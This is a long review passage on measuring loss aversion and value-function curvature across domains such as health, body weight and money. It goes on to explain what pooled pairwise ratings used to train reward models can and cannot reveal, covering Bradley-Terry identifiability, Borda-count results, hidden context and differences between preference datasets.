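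Median loss aversion ranged from 1.88 to 2.13 by Köbberling and Wakker's definition and from 1.94 to 2.51 by Kahneman and Tversky's. A joint test of all four states found no significant difference. The medians are close to the average for money, but Attema and colleagues had found much less loss aversion for the same kind of outcome among students at the same university. The choice of method can evidently change λ as much as the choice of outcome might.

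Individual students' λ varied widely even though the medians were stable. The gap between a student's lowest and highest λ was typically four to five points. By Kahneman and Tversky's definition, 49 percent of the students were loss averse in some states of health but not in others, compared with 37 percent by Köbberling and Wakker's.

The students were hardly more consistent in loss aversion than they would have been by chance. In each state, about 88 percent were loss averse by Köbberling and Wakker's definition. If loss aversion in one state had no bearing on loss aversion in another, about 40 percent of students would switch at least once by that definition, and about 49 percent by the other. The students were somewhat more consistent in curvature, where between 73 and 79 percent switched between concave and convex, compared with about 87 percent by chance.

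Sorting people into two groups discards information, so the underlying estimates may have agreed better than this. But these choices were all about one outcome and were measured by one method in a 25-minute session. If individual loss aversion is this unstable within a single domain, the lack of a correlation between two domains is weak evidence about people's preferences.

Few students showed a systematic change in loss aversion as health got worse. By Köbberling and Wakker's definition, λ rose steadily across the four states for 8 percent of students and fell steadily for 7 percent. If the four values were in random order, each pattern would occur about 4 percent of the time. Lipman and colleagues suggest that errors early in their chain of questions may have spread to later answers. They didn't measure any state twice, so they couldn't separate such errors from real changes in preference.

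### Body weight

Lim and Bruce (2015), in *Prospect theory and body mass*, found the clearest sign that loss aversion carries over. They gave American students 140 choices about money and 140 about body weight, using the same numbers for both. For example, a gamble that might win $10 or lose $5 became one in which a person might lose 10 pounds or gain 5. Weight loss counted as a gain, so Lim and Bruce left out the few students who wanted to be heavier.

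Among the 35 students who wanted to lose weight, the correlation between λ for money and λ for weight was 0.47. For the exponents, it was 0.37 for gains and 0.50 for losses. Average λ was also similar, at 2.30 for money and 2.09 for weight.

Among the 27 students who were happy with their weight, only the exponents for losses were significantly correlated, and the correlation for λ was 0.24. Lim and Bruce conclude that the parameters measure the same thing in both domains for people who want to lose weight. That makes sense, since losing 20 pounds may be no gain for someone who is happy with their weight. But in groups this small, chance could easily produce the difference between 0.47 and 0.24.

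The correlation of 0.47 could also reflect a general tendency to reject gambles, which Lim and Bruce's model had no parameter for. In 120 of the 140 choices, the alternative to the gamble was no change, so the task was essentially to accept or reject each gamble. A student who tended to reject them would have received a high λ for both money and weight. Students may also have applied the same rule twice because the numbers were identical for money and weight.

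Another of their results shows a real difference between the domains. Among students who wanted to lose weight, heavier ones were more willing to gamble on weight loss. Body mass index had a correlation of 0.52 with the exponent for weight loss, but only −0.06 with the exponent for gains of money. Random error could weaken a correlation with body mass index, but it couldn't create one for weight loss and nearly eliminate it for money.

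The difference may reflect how much weight students want to lose rather than a special attitude to risk. A lighter student who wants to lose 10 pounds has little use for a chance of losing 20, while a heavier student may want to lose all 20. The value function for weight loss would then bend sooner for the lighter student, much as the value of saved time depends on what a person can do with it. After Lim and Bruce controlled for the share of body weight that each student wanted to lose, body mass still predicted the exponent, but the correlation fell to 0.38.

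### A general willingness to take risks

According to Xu and colleagues, earlier research shows large differences between domains but also a general disposition to take risks. These findings are compatible. Suppose each person's willingness to take risks consists of a general part and a domain-specific part, in the same proportions for money and medicine. The true correlation between the domains then equals the general part's share of the variation between people. With a correlation of 0.63, in the middle of the corrected figures for the share of gambles chosen, the general part would account for 63 percent of that variation and the specific part for 37 percent.

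Even so, a short test in one domain only weakly predicts a person's choices in another, because the test is unreliable. With an observed correlation of 0.34, a person who takes more financial risks than 84 percent of people would typically take more medical risks than about 63 percent.

A general disposition to take risks also isn't the same as loss aversion. Two people may be equally willing to gamble when they can only gain, but differ greatly when they might lose. The evidence for a general disposition comes largely from measures that combine curvature, probability weighting and sometimes loss aversion. For λ alone, the correlations range from 0.16 and 0.18 between risky and delayed money to 0.47 between money and weight. None of these experiments measured λ twice in the same domain.

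### Outcome types in the meta-analyses

A meta-analysis can compare far more people than any one experiment, but only through the averages that studies report. Brown and colleagues found that few study characteristics were substantially related to the mean λ. This is weak evidence that loss aversion is the same for all outcomes, because most of the studies used money as the reward, and even a large difference for health or time could go unnoticed.

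Differences in method also make the comparison harder. In the working paper, Brown and colleagues describe two earlier meta-analyses with lower averages than their own 1.955. One covered consumers' choices between brands and put λ at 1.49, or 1.73 after accounting for differences between studies. The other fitted the same model to the original data from 17 articles on gambles and found a λ of 1.31. Both brand figures therefore lie between two estimates based largely or entirely on money.

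Comparisons between domains also depend on how researchers summarise individual estimates of λ. In the 85 cases where Brown and colleagues had both the mean and the median, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few extremely high estimates pull a mean upwards. If one study reported a mean for time and another a median for money, people would seem about twice as averse to losing time as to losing money, even if their preferences were the same. Almost half of the 607 estimates treat all participants as one representative person, so they contain no information about individuals.

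*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of curvature and probability weighting from 166 papers and about 52,000 people, but left out loss aversion. The average exponents were about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, so the typical value function is more curved than Tversky and Kahneman's. Only 41 of the estimates, or 5 percent, came from studies with rewards other than money. The paper grouped health and time together in this category, so any difference from money could not be attributed to one or the other.

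How a study asked its questions predicted the parameters better than any other characteristic. Studies that used bisection found straighter value functions, and studies in which people picked one gamble from a menu found more curved ones. Someone who compared a bisection study of time with a menu study of money might therefore report a difference between time and money that came from the method. Imai and colleagues caution that other features of the studies may vary along with the method. Together, the characteristics they recorded explained about half of the variation in curvature between studies, but only about a fifth of the variation in probability weighting.

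Average parameters can still help predict how a new group will behave. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, used Imai and colleagues' results to predict the sure amounts that people in another experiment would accept in place of gambles to win money. Without fitting to that experiment, prospect theory had 66 percent of the predictive power it had after fitting. The published parameters were less suitable for losses.

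## What pooled pairwise ratings can reveal in theory

Experimenters who measure a value function choose the amounts, state the probabilities and usually set the reference point. A rater who compares two chatbot responses reports only which one is better. Mathematics can show how much even an unlimited number of these reports would reveal about a value function, and what happens when a developer pools reports from people with different standards, but not how people actually value text.

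### Curvature and noise

Suppose a reader cares only about time, and one response would save 30 minutes while another would save 20. The reader prefers the first response whether α is 0.5, 0.88 or 1.65, because every increasing value function ranks 30 above 20. If people never made mistakes, such comparisons would reveal only the order of the outcomes, not the shape of the value function.

Inconsistent choices are more informative than consistent ones. If people pick saving 20 minutes over saving 10 in 80 percent of comparisons, but 120 over 110 in only 55 percent, ten extra minutes seem to matter less when the saving is already large. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), comparisons with Boltzmann noise, the kind of randomness in the Bradley-Terry model, reveal the sizes of differences, while noiseless comparisons reveal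 only the order. With this kind of noise, the frequency of errors shows how close two options are in value.

Pooled pairwise ratings can reveal the shape of a value function only if the researcher knows how raters' errors depend on value. Suppose raters prefer saving 20 minutes to saving 10 in 73 percent of comparisons, and prefer 40 to 20 and 80 to 40 equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each doubling of the time saved then adds one point of value. That makes the value function logarithmic, which is more curved than any of the power functions measured for money. But a straight-line value function could produce the same percentages if raters make larger errors when they judge larger amounts.

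Comparing 10 minutes with 40 might separate these two explanations, but not all the others. If the amount of noise can differ freely from pair to pair, any increasing value function can fit any set of results in which people choose the larger saving more than half the time.

Researchers usually rule this out by assumption. In what *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) calls a Fechnerian model, the chance of choosing x over x′ is F(u(x) − u(x′)), where u is the value of an option and F is the same function for every pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function for F. Even then, the probability depends on the difference in value divided by the amount of noise, so researchers have to fix the noise level. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) treats it as known in advance. Reward-model training in effect sets it to 1, so one point of score is the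 difference in value at which people choose the higher-valued option 73 percent of the time.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out in *Time Will Tell* that inconsistent choices don't reveal preferences without assumptions about how the noise is distributed. A person who picks A 60 percent of the time may still value B more on average, if B seems far better on the other occasions. The paper shows that choices and response times together can reveal preferences without those assumptions, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better.

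Response times are hard to compare in pooled data because some raters are faster than others. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *ResponseRank* by generating choices and response times from known values, then multiplying the times by a different random factor in each of five groups. They correlated the true sizes of the differences in value with the sizes that a trained model predicted. When the simulated choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, the correlation was 0.53 for a model trained on choices alone. Adding response times raised it to 0.68 if the training compared times only within a group, but lowered it to 0.38 if it compared times across groups.

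Most preference datasets don't show how often people would agree on a given pair of responses. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) note in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that these datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses. The reward model has to estimate the level of agreement on each pair from similar pairs, so any curvature it learns also depends on which pairs it treats as similar.

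### Loss aversion and the reference point

Even without noise, loss aversion can show up in choices that trade one kind of outcome for another. Suppose a rater values gaining 30 minutes as much as gaining €12, and has a λ of 2 for money and 1.3 for time. Response A would save 30 minutes more than response B but cost €10 more. For simplicity, assume that the value functions are linear on each side of the reference point.

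If B is the reference point, moving to A gains 30 minutes, worth 12, and loses €10, which weighs 20. The total is −8, so the rater prefers B. If A is the reference point, moving to B gains €10, worth 10, and loses 30 minutes, which weighs 1.3 × 12, or 15.6. The total is −5.6, so the rater prefers A. The rater prefers whichever response is the reference point, although the responses are the same in both cases.

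The reference point could also be worse or better than both responses. Both would be gains in time and money if the rater had expected something slower and more expensive than either, and losses if the rater had expected something faster and cheaper.

| Reference point | A's advantage in time | A's disadvantage in money | Total for A over B | Extra price at which the rater is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
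| Response B | 12 | 20 | −8 | €6.00 |
| Response A | 15.6 | 10 | +5.6 | €15.60 |
| Slower and more expensive than both | 12 | 10 | +2 | €12.00 |
| Faster and cheaper than both | 15.6 | 20 | −4.4 | €7.80 |

A researcher who knew the reference points could recover both coefficients from the prices in the last column. Dividing €12 by €6 gives a λ of 2 for money, and dividing €15.60 by €12 gives a λ of 1.3 for time. De Borger and Fosgerau used much the same method on the four kinds of choice they offered Danish drivers.

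A single reference point would not be enough to identify loss aversion. If every rater measured gains and losses from B, they would choose exactly like people who have no loss aversion and value half an hour at €6. Researchers could infer a low price for time from the data, but not how much of it was due to a dislike of losing money.

Preference datasets don't record reference points, and a rater who sees two new responses side by side has no obvious one. Some raters may use the response they read first, others the answer they would have written themselves. Suppose half the raters use A as their reference point and half use B, and €4 of value corresponds to one point of score. Raters who use B then choose A about 12 percent of the time, and those who use A choose it about 80 percent of the time. The pooled figure is 46 percent, so a reward model would learn a gap of −0.16, which is close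 to indifference even though the two groups have strong and opposite preferences.

### What preference probabilities leave open

Even knowing every preference probability exactly would not determine how good or bad the responses seem to people. *KTO* proves this for prospect theory in Theorem 4.2. The theorem assumes that a person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards r, and that the value of a response is σ(β(r − z₀)), where z₀ is the reference point and β controls how quickly the value levels off. This logistic function replaces prospect theory's power function because it is easier to use in training.

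Adding the same amount, h, to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, as explained earlier. It also doesn't change which language model is best under the usual training objective. That model multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Adding h multiplies all these factors by the same number, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. But the values change, because z₀ stays fixed.

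Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and −1, with a reference point of 0 and a β of 1, and we then add 2 to both rewards. The last column uses Tversky and Kahneman's function, with its median parameters, instead of the logistic one.

| Rewards | Chance of preferring the better response | Logistic values | Tversky and Kahneman's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 88% | 0.73 and 0.27 | 1.00 and −2.25 |
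| 3 and 1 | 88% | 0.95 and 0.73 | 2.63 and 1.00 |

Before the change, the person considers one response good and the other bad. Afterwards, they consider both good. Under Tversky and Kahneman's function, the difference in value between the responses is about twice as large before the change, when the worse response is a loss (3.25 compared with 1.63), but the person's choices are the same.

The theorem depends on holding the reference point fixed. If people judged each response against the average reward of the responses to that prompt, adding h would also raise the reference point by h, and the values would not change. The assumptions, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call mild, are reasonable if a rater's neutral point comes from outside, such as from the quality of other chatbots. They are less reasonable if raters judge responses mainly against one another, and the same paper's general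 definition of the reference point is an average reward over responses to the same prompt.

If people choose by subjective value, a researcher can find the boundary between gains and losses in an experiment with minutes or euros by plotting the fitted scores against the amounts and looking for the point where the curve suddenly gets steeper. This method doesn't work for text because text has no such scale.

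### When the prompt reveals the domain

A flexible reward model trained on pooled ratings can still apply a different standard to each domain, as long as the domain can be identified from the prompt.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) wanted to study ratings whose criterion is hidden from the reward model. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model did not receive the raters' instructions, but the criterion could be inferred from the prompts, because most of those in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. Models trained on the combined data scored responses to harmful requests by harmlessness and responses to ordinary requests by helpfulness. To hide the criterion properly, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel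 a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

However, scores from separate functions are not necessarily comparable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that researchers fix the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores by a convention, such as making the scores sum to zero. If raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, each group has its own constant, so the data don't support ranking a poem with a score of 4 above a program with a score of 2. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that comparing scores across such domains is "not grounded".

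The constants don't matter when a language model only has to choose among responses to one prompt. The sizes of the gaps between responses' scores matter more, because training shifts the model further toward the better response when the gap is large. If the penalty for drifting from the original model has a strength of 1, a two-point gap multiplies the odds of the better response by 7.4, and a one-point gap by only 2.7. When a model can't improve on every prompt at once, the gaps also influence which prompts it improves on.

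Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only which response is preferred, and not by how much, can always find the model its developer would like best. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. Counting wins favours the second model by two prompts to one. Measuring how often people choose each response doesn't solve the problem. Close to 100 percent of people would prefer the corrected medical advice to the dangerous version, and close to 100 percent would prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign the two corrections equal value.

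Such trade-offs occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples while training a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

Whitfill and Slocum also asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. After adjusting for differences between raters, the amounts were more concentrated around the middle than a logistic distribution, which Whitfill and Slocum count as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This evidence is weak because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgements of one pair, but makes no assumption about how true differences vary between pairs.

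Asking for amounts of money makes answers about code and medicine comparable only if money measures value consistently across both. Whitfill and Slocum assume that value rises in proportion to money. With loss aversion, people can be willing to pay far less for an improvement than they would demand to give it up, as in the Danish drivers' answers about travel time.

### When the domain is hidden

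Suppose a user asks, "Is it safe to skip the last step?" without saying what the steps are for. Response A is a short yes, and response B explains when skipping a step could be dangerous. In 60 percent of the ratings, the rater is thinking of a recipe and prefers A by three points. In the other 40 percent, the rater is thinking of a course of medicine and prefers B by six points.

If the earlier conversation made the subject clear, a reward model could learn both gaps. Without it, the model has to give each response one score. Averaging the raters' values would favour B, since 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 is −0.6. But training doesn't average values. It fits the proportion of raters who choose each response, and the overall chance of choosing A is

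0.6 × σ(3) + 0.4 × σ(−6) = 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.002 ≈ 0.57.

The best-fitting gap is log(0.57/0.43), or about +0.29, so the model scores A higher. If B were better by 60 points instead of six in the medical case, B's average value would be 22.2 points higher than A's, but the learned gap would still be about +0.29, because raters who are already almost certain to choose B can't express that its advantage is ten times larger.

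Siththaranjan and colleagues derive the general rule. Let p(a, b) be the share of ratings that prefer response a to response b, averaged over everything the model can't observe. For n possible responses, the Borda count of a is

BC(a) = (1/n) × (p(a, b₁) + p(a, b₂) + … + p(a, bₙ)),

where the comparison of a with itself counts as one half. It is the average chance that a beats a randomly chosen response, and it gives the same ranking as a voting method in which a candidate earns one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The theorem states that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled data gives response a a higher score than response b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

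The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, a response's predicted chances of beating each rival add up to its actual number of wins. If they didn't, raising or lowering the response's score would improve the fit. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted total, a response with more actual wins must have a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking stays the same if training also includes a standard penalty on large scores.

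The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, scores can take any value, and every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared. If some pairs appear more often, training gives them more weight, and the resulting ranking may differ from the Borda ranking. When a dataset has only two responses to each prompt, the Borda winner is the response the majority prefers. Averaging beyond that pair happens only to the extent that the model treats different prompts as alike.

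With three or more responses, the learned ranking can contradict both the majority and the average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. Response a is worth 10 in 60 percent of the ratings and 0 in the rest. Response b is worth 3 in 90 percent and 1 in the rest. Response c is always worth 2. Every rater chooses the response they value more.

| Response | Average value | Beats a | Beats b | Beats c | Borda count |
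|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6.0 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| b | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
| c | 2.0 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

Response a has the highest average value and wins both of its comparisons, but b has the highest Borda count because it beats c so reliably. The best-fitting scores put b about 0.15 points above a. The model therefore predicts that 54 percent of raters prefer b to a, but 60 percent actually prefer a. Without c in the data, a would score higher than b. The learned order of two responses can thus depend on which other responses the developer included, and these may differ between coding and medical data.

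No method of fitting pooled pairwise comparisons can recover raters' average values in general. Suppose half the raters consider b three points better than a and the other half consider it one point worse, so b is one point better on average. In a second population, half consider b one point better and the other half consider it three points worse, so b is one point worse on average. If raters always choose the option they prefer, both populations split 50–50, and no algorithm can distinguish them from these comparisons.

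Pooled comparisons also hide compromises. If one rater ranks three responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, both put A second. If their rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A, then A is one rater's favourite and the other's last choice. Every pair of responses splits evenly in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the pooled data whether A is acceptable to everyone or divides people. A developer who keeps each rater's full ranking can see the difference.

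### When a Borda ranking is defensible

Ranking responses by Borda count gives the same order as ranking them by average value if the hidden context acts like ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for cases where the context adds independent random variation with the same distribution to every response's value, provided that small differences between responses still affect the choices. Momentary lapses of attention may fit that description. A rater's general leniency doesn't matter either, because it raises both responses' scores equally.

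The conditions under which a Borda ranking matches average value tend not to hold when the domain is hidden and people value outcomes differently in different domains, because a change of domain then affects some responses differently from others. In the example of the skipped step, thinking of medicine instead of a recipe makes B better and A worse.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile across raters, where its percentile for each rater is the percentage of responses that the rater considers worse, counting ties as half. If a rater ranks a dangerous answer last, its percentile for that rater is the same whether the rater considers it slightly or catastrophically worse than the others. Changing λ or the curvature of a rater's value function affects the percentiles only if it changes the rater's order of preference.

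Pooling pairwise ratings can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. If 80 percent of users lose one point from seeing the information and 20 percent gain 20 points, showing it produces an average gain of 3.2 points, but a reward model trained on the pooled ratings would favour leaving it out.

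Averaging raters' values gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. It also requires one rater's points to be comparable with another's, and pairwise comparisons can't show whether they are. A Borda ranking avoids this problem by averaging percentiles, which give every rater the same range. It is therefore easier to defend for questions of taste, where equal influence seems fair, than for errors that could seriously harm a few people.

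Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants A to win can mark its closest rival as worse than responses they consider poor. This probably matters little for paid raters with no stake in the outcome, but could matter when a company learns from its own customers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats the Borda result as one case of a general problem where a training loss acts as a voting rule that nobody deliberately chose.

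Sometimes no set of scores fits the pooled ratings. Suppose a third of raters judge by time saved and rank three responses A, B, C. Another third judge by cost and rank them B, C, A, and the rest judge by risk to health and rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Scores can't reproduce this cycle, because if A scores above B and B above C, A must also score above C. The best-fitting reward model gives all three the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair. This would suggest that people have no preference, even though each rater is consistent.

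Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the problem can become more visible as reward models improve. A model that can't distinguish A from C never has to rank all three. A richer representation of the responses reduces the error from treating different responses as the same, but it can increase the error from disagreements that no single score can express. The best possible fit should not get worse overall, because a model could ignore the additional detail. But that detail can't resolve the disagreement unless it includes who gave a rating or what that person had in mind.

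### Consistency that looks like value

A reward model measures differences in value relative to noise, so differences may seem to matter less in a domain where raters are less consistent. Suppose that correcting a serious error is worth two units to raters in both coding and medicine. Raters of code can run the program, so their noise level is 1. Raters of medical answers have no such check, so their noise level is 2. Raters will choose the corrected code 88 percent of the time and the corrected medical answer 73 percent of the time. The model learns a gap of two points for code and one for medicine, just as it would if medical errors mattered half as much and raters were equally consistent in both domains. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) calls this sensitivity to scale a fundamental limitation of the standard Bradley-Terry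 model.

Ratios of gaps within a domain are safer to compare across domains than the gaps themselves. If noise halves every gap in the medical data, the ratio between the gap for introducing an error and the gap for making an improvement stays the same. A researcher could compare λ this way by identifying losses and gains of equal size in both domains, but this requires a reference point and noise that affects losses and gains equally.

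Careless ratings can distort even the ratios. Suppose raters compare a baseline answer with answers that are one, two and three points better, but 20 percent of their ratings are no better than coin tosses. A model fitted to these comparisons would estimate the gaps as about 0.78, 1.42 and 1.83. Equal steps in value would appear to shrink, as they would with diminishing sensitivity. An exponent calculated from the smallest and largest gaps would be about 0.78, although the raters' true value function is linear. No estimated gap could exceed 2.2 points, however good the better answer was, because the random ratings alone would favor the baseline in 10 percent of comparisons. If raters were careless more often in one domain than another, the value function for that domain would look more curved.

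Disagreement between raters can have the same effect as carelessness, since a split vote may come from raters who are unsure or from raters who firmly disagree. A developer can separate these cases by showing the same pairs to the same people again, since people with firm opinions will repeat their answers. But repeating the pairs won't separate how much a rater values a difference from how noisy their judgments are. A rater who picks the better medical answer 73 percent of the time may care little about the difference, or may care a great deal but find it hard to see.

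## Evidence of domain differences in preference datasets

No published study appears to have measured raters' value functions separately for different outcome domains or task domains. A direct comparison would need, for example, one estimate of λ from people's ratings of medical answers and another from the same people's ratings of code. The evidence from real preference data is indirect. Some researchers have tried to detect hidden context, while others have compared datasets or estimated how much individual raters differ.

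Preference data may vary by rater, by task domain, or by an interaction of the two, as when some raters become stricter about medical questions and others more lenient.

### Predicting a spread of scores

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues developed to detect hidden context, predicts a range of scores instead. A response that everyone finds mediocre gets a narrow range, and one that half the raters love and half hate gets a wide range.

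In the simpler version, each response has a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose A has a mean of 2, B has a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The model predicts that A wins 92 percent of the time. If B's standard deviation is 3, the prediction falls to 63 percent, although the means are the same. Training can tell a wide spread from a small gap because similar responses appear in many comparisons. If a response loses to poor rivals and beats excellent ones surprisingly often, a wide spread fits its record better than any single score. The second, "categorical" version gives each response a probability for every value on a fixed scale, so its range can have two peaks.

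To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = (variance of the mean scores) / (variance of the mean scores + average variance around them).

An r² of 1 means that the text of the responses accounts for all the variation in scores. The lower the r², the more the scores depend on information missing from the model's input.

The first test of the method used artificial data, where the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, its value was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. The method correctly predicted wide ranges only for the options above 0.8.

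They then trained models on HH-RLHF's helpfulness ratings, its harmlessness ratings, and both together. They also tested ordinary reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often an ordinary model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with human raters about which of two responses was more helpful.

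| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical | Harmful answer preferred | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

In the first version, an r² of 0.89 means that the typical spread around a response's mean score was about a third of the spread of the means. With both kinds of rating, the two spreads were almost equal, so the method detected that the data mixed two criteria.

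Distributional preference learning, which predicts a distribution of scores for each response, recovered some of what an ordinary reward model loses when ratings are pooled. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile of that distribution as a pessimistic score. In the categorical version of the method, this cut the share of harmful answers preferred from 32.1 to 13.4 percent and left agreement on helpfulness unchanged at 66.2 percent. In the mean-and-variance version, the share fell from 30.5 to 20.3 percent, and agreement on helpfulness fell by two percentage points.

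This is good evidence that a difference in criteria can survive in pooled ratings. But the difference came from the raters' instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that people given the same instructions apply different standards to different subjects.

In both versions, r² was lower for harmlessness than for helpfulness. Raters may disagree more about harm, they may have rated it less carefully, or the responses may have differed less in harmfulness, which would shrink the variance of the means. The two versions give such different figures for the same data that only comparisons within one version are meaningful.

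### Differences between datasets

Human raters also reward different things in different datasets. For *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on each of seven datasets. These neural networks described each pair of responses by a handful of features, and a language model put the features into words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered a response's chance of being preferred, after allowing for its length.

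On LMArena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. To compare the same features across datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model check 10,000 examples from each. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured critical responses that stressed negative consequences, while raters in Community Alignment, a Meta dataset, disliked them.

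These differences are between datasets, each with its own raters, instructions, prompts and responses. The people who vote for jokes on Reddit may not be the people who reject them elsewhere, or the same people may want jokes on Reddit but not from an assistant. The study also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, including mathematics and coding, because correctness may decide those ratings, so it can't compare coding with other task domains.

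Identical instructions don't make two datasets comparable, because raters can only express preferences about things that vary between the responses they see. Raters in Community Alignment and in PRISM, a dataset about values and controversial subjects, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the responses came independently from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, a single model followed instructions to write four responses to each prompt that reflected diverse values, so the responses differed more in content.

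Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how much the narrow range of values in model responses limits preference data. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. Each person chose among four responses, three of which the researchers selected to represent different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the answers of 21 language models in English matched the values of only 41 percent of people. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time on average. Asking the model for diverse values raised this to 60 percent.

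A domain difference could also be missed when the responses being compared are too similar. If neither answer to a medical question contains a mistake, a developer can't learn from the ratings how much raters mind medical mistakes. The developer could then find the same preferences in medicine and in chat only because raters never compared a medical answer that had a mistake with one that didn't.

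In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, though three quarters of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A feature's effect on ratings thus depends on how well it suits the prompts as well as how much people value it. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model might extend the penalty to questions where sustainability matters.

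They also found that giving their model the prompt as well as the responses didn't improve its predictions. The subject of a request is often clear from the responses alone. For example, an answer about "a trip to Rome under $1000" shows roughly what the user asked for. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the subject has little influence on what raters prefer.

The reasons people give for their preferences also differ between datasets. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in written comments from HelpSteer2 and PRISM. Tone came up in 3.6 percent of HelpSteer2 records and 25.5 percent of PRISM records, and fairness in 0.7 percent and 11.5 percent. But HelpSteer2 raters were explaining individual choices, while PRISM participants were describing how AI should behave in general, so the differences may come entirely from the questions they were asked.

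The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) makes it easier to compare subjects within one source. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), it contains 385,000 preferences from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Each label records which of two comments a forum's users collectively preferred. If jokes do better in the cooking forum than in the legal one, the cause may be the subject or each forum's readers, and SHP doesn't record who voted.

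### Differences between people

Other datasets link ratings to individual raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 participants, with 68,371 scored responses. A pseudonymous identifier links each score to a detailed profile of the participant. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the participants came from 75 countries but were disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking.

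Movva and colleagues used the rater identifiers in Community Alignment to estimate how much each feature's effect varied from rater to rater. Raters differed most over writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. They disliked paragraphs on average, but an estimated 18 percent preferred them. The effect had a standard deviation of 0.42 across raters, on the logarithmic scale of reward-model scores, and no other feature exceeded 0.22. The analysis estimated one preference per rater across all subjects, so it shows differences between people but can't show whether the same person wants lists for recipes and prose for condolence letters.

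Apparent differences between people can also come from the way researchers recruited them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of each dataset, then compared its predictions for pairs it had and hadn't been trained on. Rater information only modestly helped explain the results in PRISM, but it was among the most important factors in Community Alignment, mainly because the model did much worse on unseen ratings from people with at most a secondary education. These people discussed similar topics to the other raters and had similar English proficiency, but almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. The data therefore can't separate the effect of education from that of the recruitment wave.

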